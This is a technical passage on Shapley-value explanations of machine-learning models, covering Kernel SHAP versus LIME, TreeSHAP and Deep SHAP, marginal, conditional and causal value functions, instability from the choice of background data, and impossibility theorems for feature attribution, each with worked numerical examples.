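Consistency is more demanding than it looks. Basteck and Huettner point out that it makes a player's share depend only on that player's own effects, even if everyone else's contributions change. They derive the Shapley value from weaker conditions, for any number of players except two. The main new condition is that a group can't raise its combined share by moving credit around among its members.

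In their example, a company advertises through search, display and e-mail. E-mail alone has a conversion score of −10, because customers see it as spam, and e-mail with display scores 1. The managers of search and e-mail now credit 12 conversions to e-mail alone that came from e-mails following up on a search. This raises the score of e-mail alone to 2 and the score of e-mail with display to 13. E-mail's Shapley value rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the two managers' combined value doesn't change. But if they raise only the score of e-mail alone and leave e-mail with display at 1, e-mail gains 4 while search and display lose 2 each, so the two managers together gain 2 at display's expense.

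The same applies to a drug company that wants its treatment variables to look important in a model of patients' health. Shapley values protect against moving credit between treatment variables, but this protection isn't guaranteed if the change also affects how those variables combine with the patient's age or weight.

### Kernel SHAP

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression, which is how Lundberg and Lee connect them to LIME. Kernel SHAP drops LIME's penalty on complexity and uses a different kernel. A coalition with s of the M features present has the weight

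π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both. This fixes φ₀ at the value of the empty coalition and makes φ₀ and the attributions add up to the prediction.

The table below shows the weights from both kernels for ten features. LIME's column uses a kernel width of 2 and sets D² to the number of features switched off. Only the relative sizes of the weights within each column matter.

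| Features present | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | exact fit | 1 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.11 |
| 0 | exact fit | 0.08 |

Unlike LIME's weights, Kernel SHAP's are symmetric, so a copy that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a copy that loses only one. The first shows what a feature does almost on its own, and the second shows what it adds when nearly all the others are present. Copies with about half the features get the least weight individually, although there are far more of them.

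In the sickness example, the exact fit at the empty coalition makes φ₀ zero, and the exact fit at the full one makes the two attributions add up to 2. If fever gets φ, cough gets 2 − φ. The two remaining coalitions contain one symptom each, have a score of 5 and carry the same weight of 1/2. The regression therefore minimises

½(5 − φ)² + ½(5 − (2 − φ))²

The minimum is at φ = 1, so both symptoms get +1, as they did when we averaged over the orders.

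This surrogate matches the model exactly for the patient and for someone with no symptoms. For a person with only one symptom, it gives a score of 1, where the model gives 5. Counting all four combinations equally, its R² is about −0.78, which is worse than always guessing the average score of 3. Despite its name, local accuracy guarantees a match only at the input being explained, and the surrogate may be badly wrong when a single feature changes.

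LIME with a very wide kernel also gives +1 for each symptom, but it doesn't have to match any score exactly, and it misses all four by 2. The two methods agree on +1 only because there are two features. Suppose a model returns 1 when three symptoms are all present and 0 otherwise. Each symptom changes the output only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, so SHAP gives each symptom 1/3. LIME with a very wide kernel counts all four coalitions of the other two symptoms equally, so it gives each symptom 1/4.

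Lundberg and Lee compared the kernels on two decision trees in 2016. Changing the kernel noticeably altered the size of the attributions for a tree that used three of 100 features, and it reversed the direction of some estimated effects for a tree that used all ten of its features. Kernel SHAP removes the need to choose a width, but only for people who want the properties that uniquely determine its kernel. Someone who wants to know what happens when this patient loses one symptom needs the −3 that a narrow LIME kernel returns.

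The original proof of the regression theorem also had a gap. It replaced the infinite weights with a large finite weight and let that weight grow, which assumes that the best fits approach the best fit of the limiting problem. This is not always true. Van Batenburg instead treats the two exact fits as constraints, which removes two unknowns and leaves an ordinary least-squares problem whose only solution is the Shapley values.

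### Sampling coalitions

M features form 2^M coalitions. With 20 features, that is about a million coalitions, and if each one's value is averaged over 100 background cases, an exact calculation needs about 105 million runs of the model. Van Batenburg estimates that calculating one exact Shapley value for a photograph of a guitar would take at least 300 years. Approximating the whole explanation took about ten minutes.

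The oldest way to approximate Shapley values is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders. Kernel SHAP instead samples coalitions, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and solves the constrained regression on that sample. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy, particularly with a penalty added to the regression.

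The regression forces the attributions to add up to the correct total whether it uses 50 sampled coalitions or 50,000. A user therefore can't judge the accuracy of individual attributions by checking their total.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this error. They ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a model trained on census data and compared the results with values from a very long run. Nearly all the error was variance (scatter between runs) rather than bias (a shift in the same direction every time). They also derived a provably unbiased version, but they advise against it because its variance was much larger. On the census data, it needed about 30 times as many coalitions for the same accuracy.

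In their measurements, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. They could not prove this for the original Kernel SHAP, but the pattern can still be used to estimate the error. While the main calculation runs, the program also computes several independent estimates from small batches of coalitions, measures their variance, and scales it down to the full sample to give a confidence interval for each attribution.

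They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If those attributions are 0.4 and −0.1, the threshold is 0.005. The order of the main features should be reliable at that point, but an attribution of 0.002 could still have the wrong sign.

Covert and Lee also propose drawing coalitions in pairs, each with its complement, so that every feature is present in exactly one of the two. This very small change to the program made Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average across four data sets, with gains ranging from 2.5 times on breast cancer data to almost 14 times on German credit data. As with LIME, however, more samples reduce only the sampling error, so a narrow confidence interval does not show whether the value function was a sensible choice.

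### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

If the model's structure is known, a program can often avoid sampling. TreeSHAP does this for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests. It computes the value of a coalition by averaging the scores at a tree's end points, called leaves, and needs only the share of cases that belongs to each leaf.

Suppose a tree for the sickness score splits first on fever and then on cough. To find the value of the coalition that contains only fever, TreeSHAP follows the "fever" branch. At the cough split, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. If 40% of the patients with fever also had a cough, the result is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8.

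As Kumar and colleagues explain, the tree already stores these proportions from training, so the method needs no random copies. A path to a leaf usually involves only a few features, so the algorithm can avoid going through all 2^M coalitions. By additivity, the attributions for a forest are the combined attributions of its trees. TreeSHAP's values can still differ from Kernel SHAP's for the same model, because the two may fill in absent features differently.

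Deep SHAP explains a neural network's prediction by combining Shapley values computed for the network's simple components. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes contributions backwards through a network by comparing the input with a reference input. For each component, Deep SHAP divides the Shapley value of an incoming signal by that signal's difference from its average. This gives a multiplier, the change in output per unit of input. Deep SHAP then multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network, adds up the paths, and multiplies the total by the feature's own difference from its average.

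This is fast because the Shapley values of the components are easy to calculate. For a component that returns the largest of its inputs, as in the example of the three men, Lundberg and Lee give a procedure whose running time grows only with the square of the number of inputs.

Chaining the components together gives only approximate Shapley values, though. For example, suppose a small network adds two inputs and returns the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. The inputs are 2 and 1, and an absent input counts as 0. The sum goes from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3 and Deep SHAP assigns the inputs 1.33 and 0.67. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because the first input can exceed the threshold alone and the second can't. Both pairs add up to 2, so again the error can't be detected from the total.

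Lundberg and Lee used images of handwritten digits to test a version of DeepLIFT revised to approximate Shapley values more closely. For each method, they removed the 20% of pixels it rated best for turning an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, methods closer to the Shapley values shifted the network's output further towards 3. The result supports their approach, but 20 images of a single pair of digits are limited evidence.

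### In what sense SHAP is local

SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but the altered copies can be very different from the patient's record. For a record with 30 features, half of the Shapley average comes from coalitions with fewer than 15 features, in which most values come from other people. SHAP's required properties determine its kernel, so users can't reduce the influence of these copies by adjusting a kernel width.

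Some of the copies may not resemble any real case. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. If the first two keep their values of 2 and 3 while the third comes from another case, the model may receive 2, 3 and −1. No such combination appeared in training, so the model's output may reflect little that it learned from the data. That output still counts as much toward the attributions for an ordinary input as it would if the copy were realistic.

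## What it means for a feature to be absent

Calculating Shapley values requires a score for every coalition of features, including those that leave out most of them. A model trained on ten columns can't supply these scores directly because it needs all ten inputs. Analysts could train a separate model for each set of features, as in an older method for linear regression that Lundberg and Lee describe, but then most of the scores would come from models other than the one being explained. LIME and SHAP keep the original model and substitute values for the missing features, so the attributions depend on which values are used.

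The sickness score example has obscured this choice so far because "no cough" meant both that a patient doesn't cough and that the cough feature is absent. But a patient who doesn't cough still has a value for that feature, which is 0. A feature is absent when the explanation withholds its value, whatever that value is.

### Three value functions

In the formulas below, x_S stands for the actual values of the features in coalition S, f is the model, and "rest" marks the features outside S.

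| Version | v(S) | Source of the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_rest) | One chosen reference input b |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Background cases, whatever the values in S |
| Conditional | E[f(x_S, X_rest) given X_S = x_S] | Only cases that share the values in S |

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that marginal values are also called "interventional" and conditional values "observational".

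Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, of whom 40 have both fever and cough, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. A model gives a score of 2 to patients with both symptoms and 5 to patients with only a fever, and we want to explain the score of 5. To value the coalition that contains only fever, we need a substitute for the cough feature. A baseline patient without symptoms has no cough, so the score stays at 5. The marginal version takes the cough feature from a random patient, and since half of all patients cough, the value is the average of 2 and 5, or 3.5. The conditional version takes it from a random patient with a fever, and since 80% of those patients cough, the value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6.

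| | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| v(fever) | 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| v(cough) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| v(both) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attribution of fever | +5 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Attribution of cough | 0 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

The cough feature gets a positive number in two columns because this patient doesn't cough, and a cough together with a fever would have lowered the score to 2. The baseline patient doesn't cough either, so the feature gets zero in the baseline column, as any feature does when its value equals the baseline's.

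All three columns contain correct Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude from such differences that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning when people apply it to models. This slightly overstates the problem, because the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for a given value function.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a marginal Shapley value is the average of the values obtained by using each background case in turn as the baseline. In the clinic, using the 40 patients without symptoms as baselines gives 5 for fever and 0 for cough, and using the 40 with both symptoms gives 0 and 3. The 10 who only cough give 1 and −1, and the 10 who only have a fever give 0 for both. The averages are 2.1 and 1.1, as in the table. Fever's +2.1 therefore combines comparisons with very different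 patients and equals none of the individual values. A single average patient, who here would have half a fever and half a cough, can't replace this averaging unless the model is linear.

Even the marginal version can give different numbers to two features that a model treats identically. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input being explained. If the first feature is 2 in 10% of cases and the second is 2 in 90%, their attributions are 0.9 and 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the difference makes sense because the rarer value contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average. Their reply seems right, provided the reader knows that the attributions measure distance from the average.

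### A wider range of substitutes

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, sort the versions in practical use by how they represent absence.

| Version | Substitute values | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | A reference input, such as all zeros or all averages | Very sensitive to the reference |
| Uniform | Any value within set limits, all equally likely | Ignores the data |
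| Marginal | Absent features together, from one background case | Breaks their link to the present features |
| Joint-marginal | Each absent feature separately, from its own column | Breaks every link between features |
| Conditional | Values that fit the present features | Hard to estimate with many features |
| Search counterfactual | An altered input that gets a chosen outcome | Slow, and sensitive to the search settings |
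| Filtered conditional | Background cases whose scores lie in a chosen range | Unstable under small changes to the input |

Features in tabular data rarely have a neutral reference value. Zero may be a sensible number of missed payments, but it is an impossible body temperature for a living patient. Limiting the background data to a particular group suits questions about a specific comparison. If a refused applicant asks how they differ from people who got a loan, the background should consist of approved applicants, because averaging over everyone would make a different comparison.

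LIME involves the same kind of choice. For tabular data, it samples each column separately, which breaks every link between features, as the joint-marginal version does.

### SHAP's definition and its software

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Since the conditional distribution is hard to obtain, they proposed two simplifications. If the features are independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, it only needs to be run once, with the absent features set to their averages.

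Kernel SHAP uses the first simplification. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes the calculation. For each coalition, the program takes training cases, replaces the values of the features in the coalition with those from the input, runs the model on each result and averages the scores. When features depend on one another, this gives the marginal value function, not the one in SHAP's definition.

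The leaf-counting form of TreeSHAP from the previous section comes closer to the conditional version, because it follows training cases that match the known features. But as Kumar and colleagues note, a tree stores nothing about features it doesn't use, so this method can't give them credit. Aas and colleagues found that its estimates of conditional values can be very inaccurate when features are dependent. Janzing and colleagues report that the developers later changed SHAP's tree explainer to the marginal version.

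Papers from 2026 disagree about which version is now the standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says it is the conditional one. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the marginal one has become dominant, that SHAP's creators came to favour it, and that the most common software uses it. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) also reports that the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones and can be slower. A user who reads the 2017 definition and then runs the usual software may therefore misunderstand what the numbers mean.

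### The case for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the inputs the algorithm receives. If a patient's temperature changed, other things about the patient would probably change too, but when a nurse types a different temperature into the model, only that input changes.

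An explanation of the model is about the numbers typed into it. In causal inference, setting a variable from outside is an intervention, written do(X_S = x_S). Intervening on the inputs in S leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, so the expected output is exactly the marginal value. This holds however the features affect each other in the world, because the model's inputs always cause its output.

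A simple example is a model with two yes/no features that always agree. Half of all cases have two ones and half have two zeros, and the model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For an input of two ones, the score is 1, compared with an average of 0.5 across all cases. The marginal version of SHAP gives the whole difference of 0.5 to the first feature. In the conditional version, learning either feature reveals the score, so each gets 0.25.

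The second feature's nonzero attribution doesn't contradict the theorem that gives zero to a player who never changes the value. The feature never changes the model's output, but it does change the conditional value function. Ensuring that unused features get zero requires a separate condition on the model, which the axioms of game theory don't include.

Sundararajan and Najmi observed the effect in data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, and the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. This could mislead an auditor who wants to confirm that a model ignores a protected characteristic, such as sex.

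### Inputs that cannot occur

The drawback of the marginal version is that it queries the model on unrealistic inputs, such as the previous section's copies in which a column no longer equals the product of two others. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) attributes this objection to Frye, Feige and Rowat.

Marginal SHAP values can be badly misleading even for a very simple model. Suppose columns B and C are always equal, and a model computes 3B − 2C, which equals B on every real case. For an input where both columns are one unit above average, the marginal version gives B +3 and C −2. If training had produced the formula B instead, the values would be +1 and 0, although the two models always give the same output on real data. The conditional version gives 0.5 to each column under both formulas. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues more generally that baseline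 and marginal methods overemphasise a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure.

One defence of +3 and −2 is that the model does compute 3B − 2C. If B and C are readings from two sensors and one fails, the columns stop being equal, and +3 and −2 correctly indicate that the output will swing. For a reader who cares only about ordinary cases, where B and C are equal, the same numbers are an accident of training. The problem is worse for complex models, because their behaviour far from the training data may follow no rule that anyone intended. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and co-authors showing that models can be built to exploit unrealistic queries, so that their explanations look fair when their decisions are not.

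### The case for the conditional version

Aas and colleagues argue that the value of a coalition should be the best estimate of the model's prediction for someone who knows only the features in that coalition. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average prediction conditional on those features. For example, if we know that a patient has a fever, and most feverish patients at the clinic cough, it would be odd to estimate the score as if fever and coughing were unrelated.

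The conditional version can also reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues used data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no importance, while the conditional version gave it noticeable importance because it is correlated with features in the model. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, that importance could alert an auditor to indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

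The main practical difficulty is estimation, because nearly all of the 2^M coalitions need their own conditional distribution. Looking up exact matches in the data usually fails. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, knowing any one feature leaves only that patient. The first feature to join then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model.

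Aas and colleagues tried several approximations. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Another weights the training cases by their closeness to the input, measured only on the features in the coalition. The width of this weighting, σ, is a setting much like LIME's kernel width, which Kernel SHAP had removed. A small σ gives noisy results because it relies on a few close cases. A very large σ weights all cases equally, which gives the same marginal values as Kernel SHAP.

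The researchers tested the methods on simulated data for which they could compute exact conditional values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative beat it once the correlations exceeded 0.05. This is good evidence that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional values poorly when features are correlated. It doesn't show whether conditional values are the right goal, because the researchers used them as the standard of accuracy.

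### Duplicate columns

The conditional version has another problem, which better estimation can't fix. Suppose a model has features A and B, with v(A) = 2, v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 10, and the empty coalition is worth 0. A adds 2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B adds 6 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 7.

If we add a column C that is an exact copy of B, the predictions don't change. Under the conditional version, knowing C gives the same information as knowing B, so v(C) = 6, v(AC) = 10, and knowing both B and C adds nothing over knowing one of them.

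| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

B used to have more than twice A's attribution, and now they are equal. Adding B's and C's attributions doesn't restore the old result either, since they sum to 6.67. A gains because it now joins after at least one copy of B in two thirds of the orders, up from half. Kumar and colleagues, who derived the general formulas, give the example of a fairness audit where B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly. Two audits of effectively the same model would report different numbers depending on whether C is included as a feature.

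In the marginal version, a copy that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero and doesn't affect the other features' attributions. But if training spreads the model's reliance over both copies, the marginal attributions also change. Near-copies, such as income before and after tax, are more common in data sets than exact copies, so anyone reading a ranking needs to know which columns overlap.

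### Causal and asymmetric versions

Frye and co-authors proposed the rule mentioned in the previous section, which counts only orders in which causes join before their effects, and they call the results asymmetric Shapley values. If C is an effect of B, it never adds anything and gets zero. Kumar and colleagues say that A and B keep the values they had without C, but this depends on how the orders are weighted. If the three orders in the table that put B before C count equally, A gets 3.33 and B gets 6.67. A and B keep their original 3 and 7 if the order A, B, C carries half the total weight, for instance when C always joins last and the two remaining orders count equally.

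*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the value function but still averages over all feature orders. The new function gives what the model would predict if someone set the features in S in the real world and any effects on the other features followed. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls this the interventional baseline, which can be confusing because other papers use "interventional" for the marginal version, where someone changes only the model's inputs.

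For example, suppose exercise lowers body weight, and a model predicts heart disease from weight alone. The marginal version gives exercise no credit. The causal version gives it credit for an indirect effect, because more exercise would change the weight that the model receives. If the model used only exercise, the conditional version would still give weight some credit, because weight is a clue to how much a person exercises. The causal version would give weight no credit, since in this example changing a person's weight doesn't change their exercise.

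The causal version seems closest to the question a patient faces when deciding what to do, but it requires a causal account of the features, which analysts often lack. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal versions out of their comparison partly for this reason. They also judged these versions too slow for fraud detection, where a system has to respond within milliseconds.

### Choosing by purpose

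Chen and colleagues argue that neither main version is better in general. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". The paper's example is the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with an input of three ones. Every feature has mean zero and the same variance. The two versions agree when the features are independent, and here both give 1, 2 and 3. If the features are normally distributed and only the last two are correlated, with correlation ρ, the conditional values become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When ρ is close to 1, the last two features get about 2.5 each, although their weights are 2 and 3.

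To test the marginal version, they trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. The design made this outcome almost certain, because for a linear score with marginal values, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average, and replacing the feature with its average removes exactly that amount from the score.

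They tested the conditional version on real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and trained a Lasso model on it. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, even when a dropped gene is the true cause. Conditional values share the credit within the group, and ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

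But the researchers got similar results with marginal values by switching to Elastic Net, a form of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting Elastic Net took seconds. For scientific discovery, choosing a suitable model may therefore be more useful than choosing a value function. Neither ranking proves that a gene is a cause, since a gene can share credit just by being correlated with one.

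### Explanation multiplicity

The marginal version still requires a choice of background cases, which the software usually draws at random. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this random draw changes the explanation. They used four data sets and five types of model, ranging from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. Keeping the trained model and the input fixed, they ran Kernel SHAP five times, each with a new random sample of 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials. This gave ten pairs of runs for every input.

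They counted a pair as unstable if its top-three lists differed by more than a reference level computed from randomly perturbed rankings. In these settings, any change in the set of three was enough. The results for FT-Transformer were:

| Data set | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
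| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| US incomes | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The usual measure of distance between two lists of attributions showed almost no instability, with 0% of pairs above its reference level. Features with similar attributions can swap ranks after a very small shift, so a ranking is less reliable than the attributions themselves. Rankings can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. One German applicant had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, but all ten pairs of runs disagreed about the top three features, and no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. That case was extreme. For the typical applicant in that data set, three features made the top three in at least four runs.

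For the three data sets with ten features or fewer, Kernel SHAP evaluated every coalition, so the differences should come from the background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, the share was practically zero when the background included all 313 training cases. But larger backgrounds take longer to run, and even with 100 rows, a single run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

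A common shortcut is to summarise the training data with K-Means, an algorithm that replaces groups of similar cases with a representative point. Repeated runs then agree closely with each other, but often differ from the result based on the full training data. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full data in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with 100 random rows. K-Means consistently estimates a different value function from the intended one, which random rows estimate with some noise. Checking that repeated runs agree would therefore favour K-Means, even when the user wants a comparison with the full data.

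Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two small data sets, this generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, and on the two large ones it changed them less. In a smaller test on the diabetes data, they compared the marginal and conditional versions. Across two neural networks, pairs of runs had the same top three features in an average of 77.0% of comparisons for the marginal version and 83.9% for the conditional one. The two estimators used different amounts and kinds of sampling, so the gap may not be due to conditioning.

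## What a contribution says about changing the input

Once an analyst has chosen a value function and a large background set, SHAP's numbers are well defined, but they only compare the actual input with background cases. The most natural reading of a positive attribution is that more of the feature would raise the score, which is a claim about how the model would respond to a different input. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, for example, computes marginal Shapley values for a model of surgical risk and explains that a positive attribution means "the feature generally increases the output of the model".

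### Counterexamples to the natural reading

Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and the feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An input of 1 gets a score of 2. The average of (x − 1)² over the background is 2, so the average score is 0. Because there is only one feature, its contribution is the whole difference, +2. But 2 is the highest score this model can give, so any change to the input lowers the score.

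Other inputs to the same model show how little the attribution and the slope have to do with each other:

| Input | Score | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| 2.41 | 0 | 0 | −2.83 |

Inputs of 0 and 2 have the same attribution, but a small increase raises the score in one case and lowers it in the other. At 2.41 the attribution is zero, although the score falls steeply as the input increases.

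Even for a linear model, the sign of a feature's attribution may not show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. In the earlier example, 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂, the first feature averages 4. If its value is 3, its attribution is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, yet raising it always raises the score. The attribution is negative because the value is below average. A reader who knows the average can recover the weight by dividing the attribution by the difference between the value and the average: −2/−1 = 2. This division doesn't give the slope for models in general. For the quadratic model at an input of 1, it gives 2, but the slope is 0.

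Raising a feature with a positive contribution can also lower the score in the earlier model that multiplies its features, where each feature gets an equal share of the prediction. If two features have values −2 and −3, the score is 6 and each gets +3, but raising the first to −1 lowers the score to 3.

In the sickness example, fever and cough each get +1, yet removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley value averages several contributions, and the effect of changing one input, here −3, is only one of them. People seem to find this way of dividing credit natural. When *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) asked 33 people to allocate blame for sickness scores among the symptoms, their answers agreed with Shapley values. But allocating blame for a score is a different task from predicting how curing a symptom would change it.

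### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, no rule for interpreting the numbers works for every model in a sufficiently rich class. The theorems concern what the model does when one feature moves within a fixed distance of its actual value and the others stay the same. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher credit score would help.

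The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. This is local accuracy with φ₀ set to that average. Linearity requires that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline.

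The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models contains some that behave in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in two linear pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size built from common ReLU units can represent such functions, but linear models cannot.

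Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The reader sees only the attributions and either rejects the null hypothesis or doesn't, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, for whichever model makes this probability lowest. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, again for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

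specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the attributions and flips a coin reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. Always rejecting also reaches it, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. In the following example, the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the applicant's value is 5, and each model's score follows straight lines between the listed points:

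| Feature value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both give the applicant a score of 1 and have an average score of 0.6, so both attributions are +0.4. But between 4 and 6, A rises and B falls. Any rule that uses only the attribution must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so their sum is at most 1, which is the bound.

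The attribution can also change while the behaviour near the input stays the same. If model A's line started at 10 instead of 0 on the far left, its average would be 2.6 and the attribution would be −1.6, but the line between 4 and 6 would be unchanged. In general, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution. For models with many features, the proof uses a function that depends on only one of them. Linearity makes it possible to consider that feature alone, and completeness determines its attribution.

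### How far the theorem reaches

The bound describes the worst case, because specificity and sensitivity depend on the least favourable model in the class. A rule that worked for 99% of models could still score zero on both. The theorem shows that a reader who knows only that the model belongs to a rich class has no guarantee of doing better than chance, but it doesn't show that trained networks resemble models A and B.

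Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At an input of 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models. The paper states only the condition that the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1, but the result also needs a condition on the average of x, such as an average of zero. For example, when n = 2 and the baseline averages of x and x² are 0.8 and 0.7, the signs differ for only about 6% of the models.

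The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. It doesn't cover gradients either, and in a small enough neighbourhood, a rule based on the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are nearly insensitive, while the bound still holds for SHAP. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a newer method for language models that is also neither complete nor linear. It uses only comparisons between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. But a method isn't necessarily reliable because the theorem doesn't cover it. LIME's coefficient for a wide kernel can have the opposite sign to the effect of removing a symptom, as the sickness example showed.

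### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks with different random seeds on each of eight real data sets, and explained the outputs for 20 test examples. Five data sets were tables, on subjects including wine and credit approval, and three were image collections. To find the correct answer for each feature they examined, they ran the network on 20 altered copies of the example, with that feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, where every pixel counted as a feature, they used a sample of ten pixels.

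The researchers set two tasks. The recourse task was to determine whether increasing a feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it, and the rule was to answer yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and the rule used the attribution's absolute value. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each task to see how many false alarms came with each rate of correct detections.

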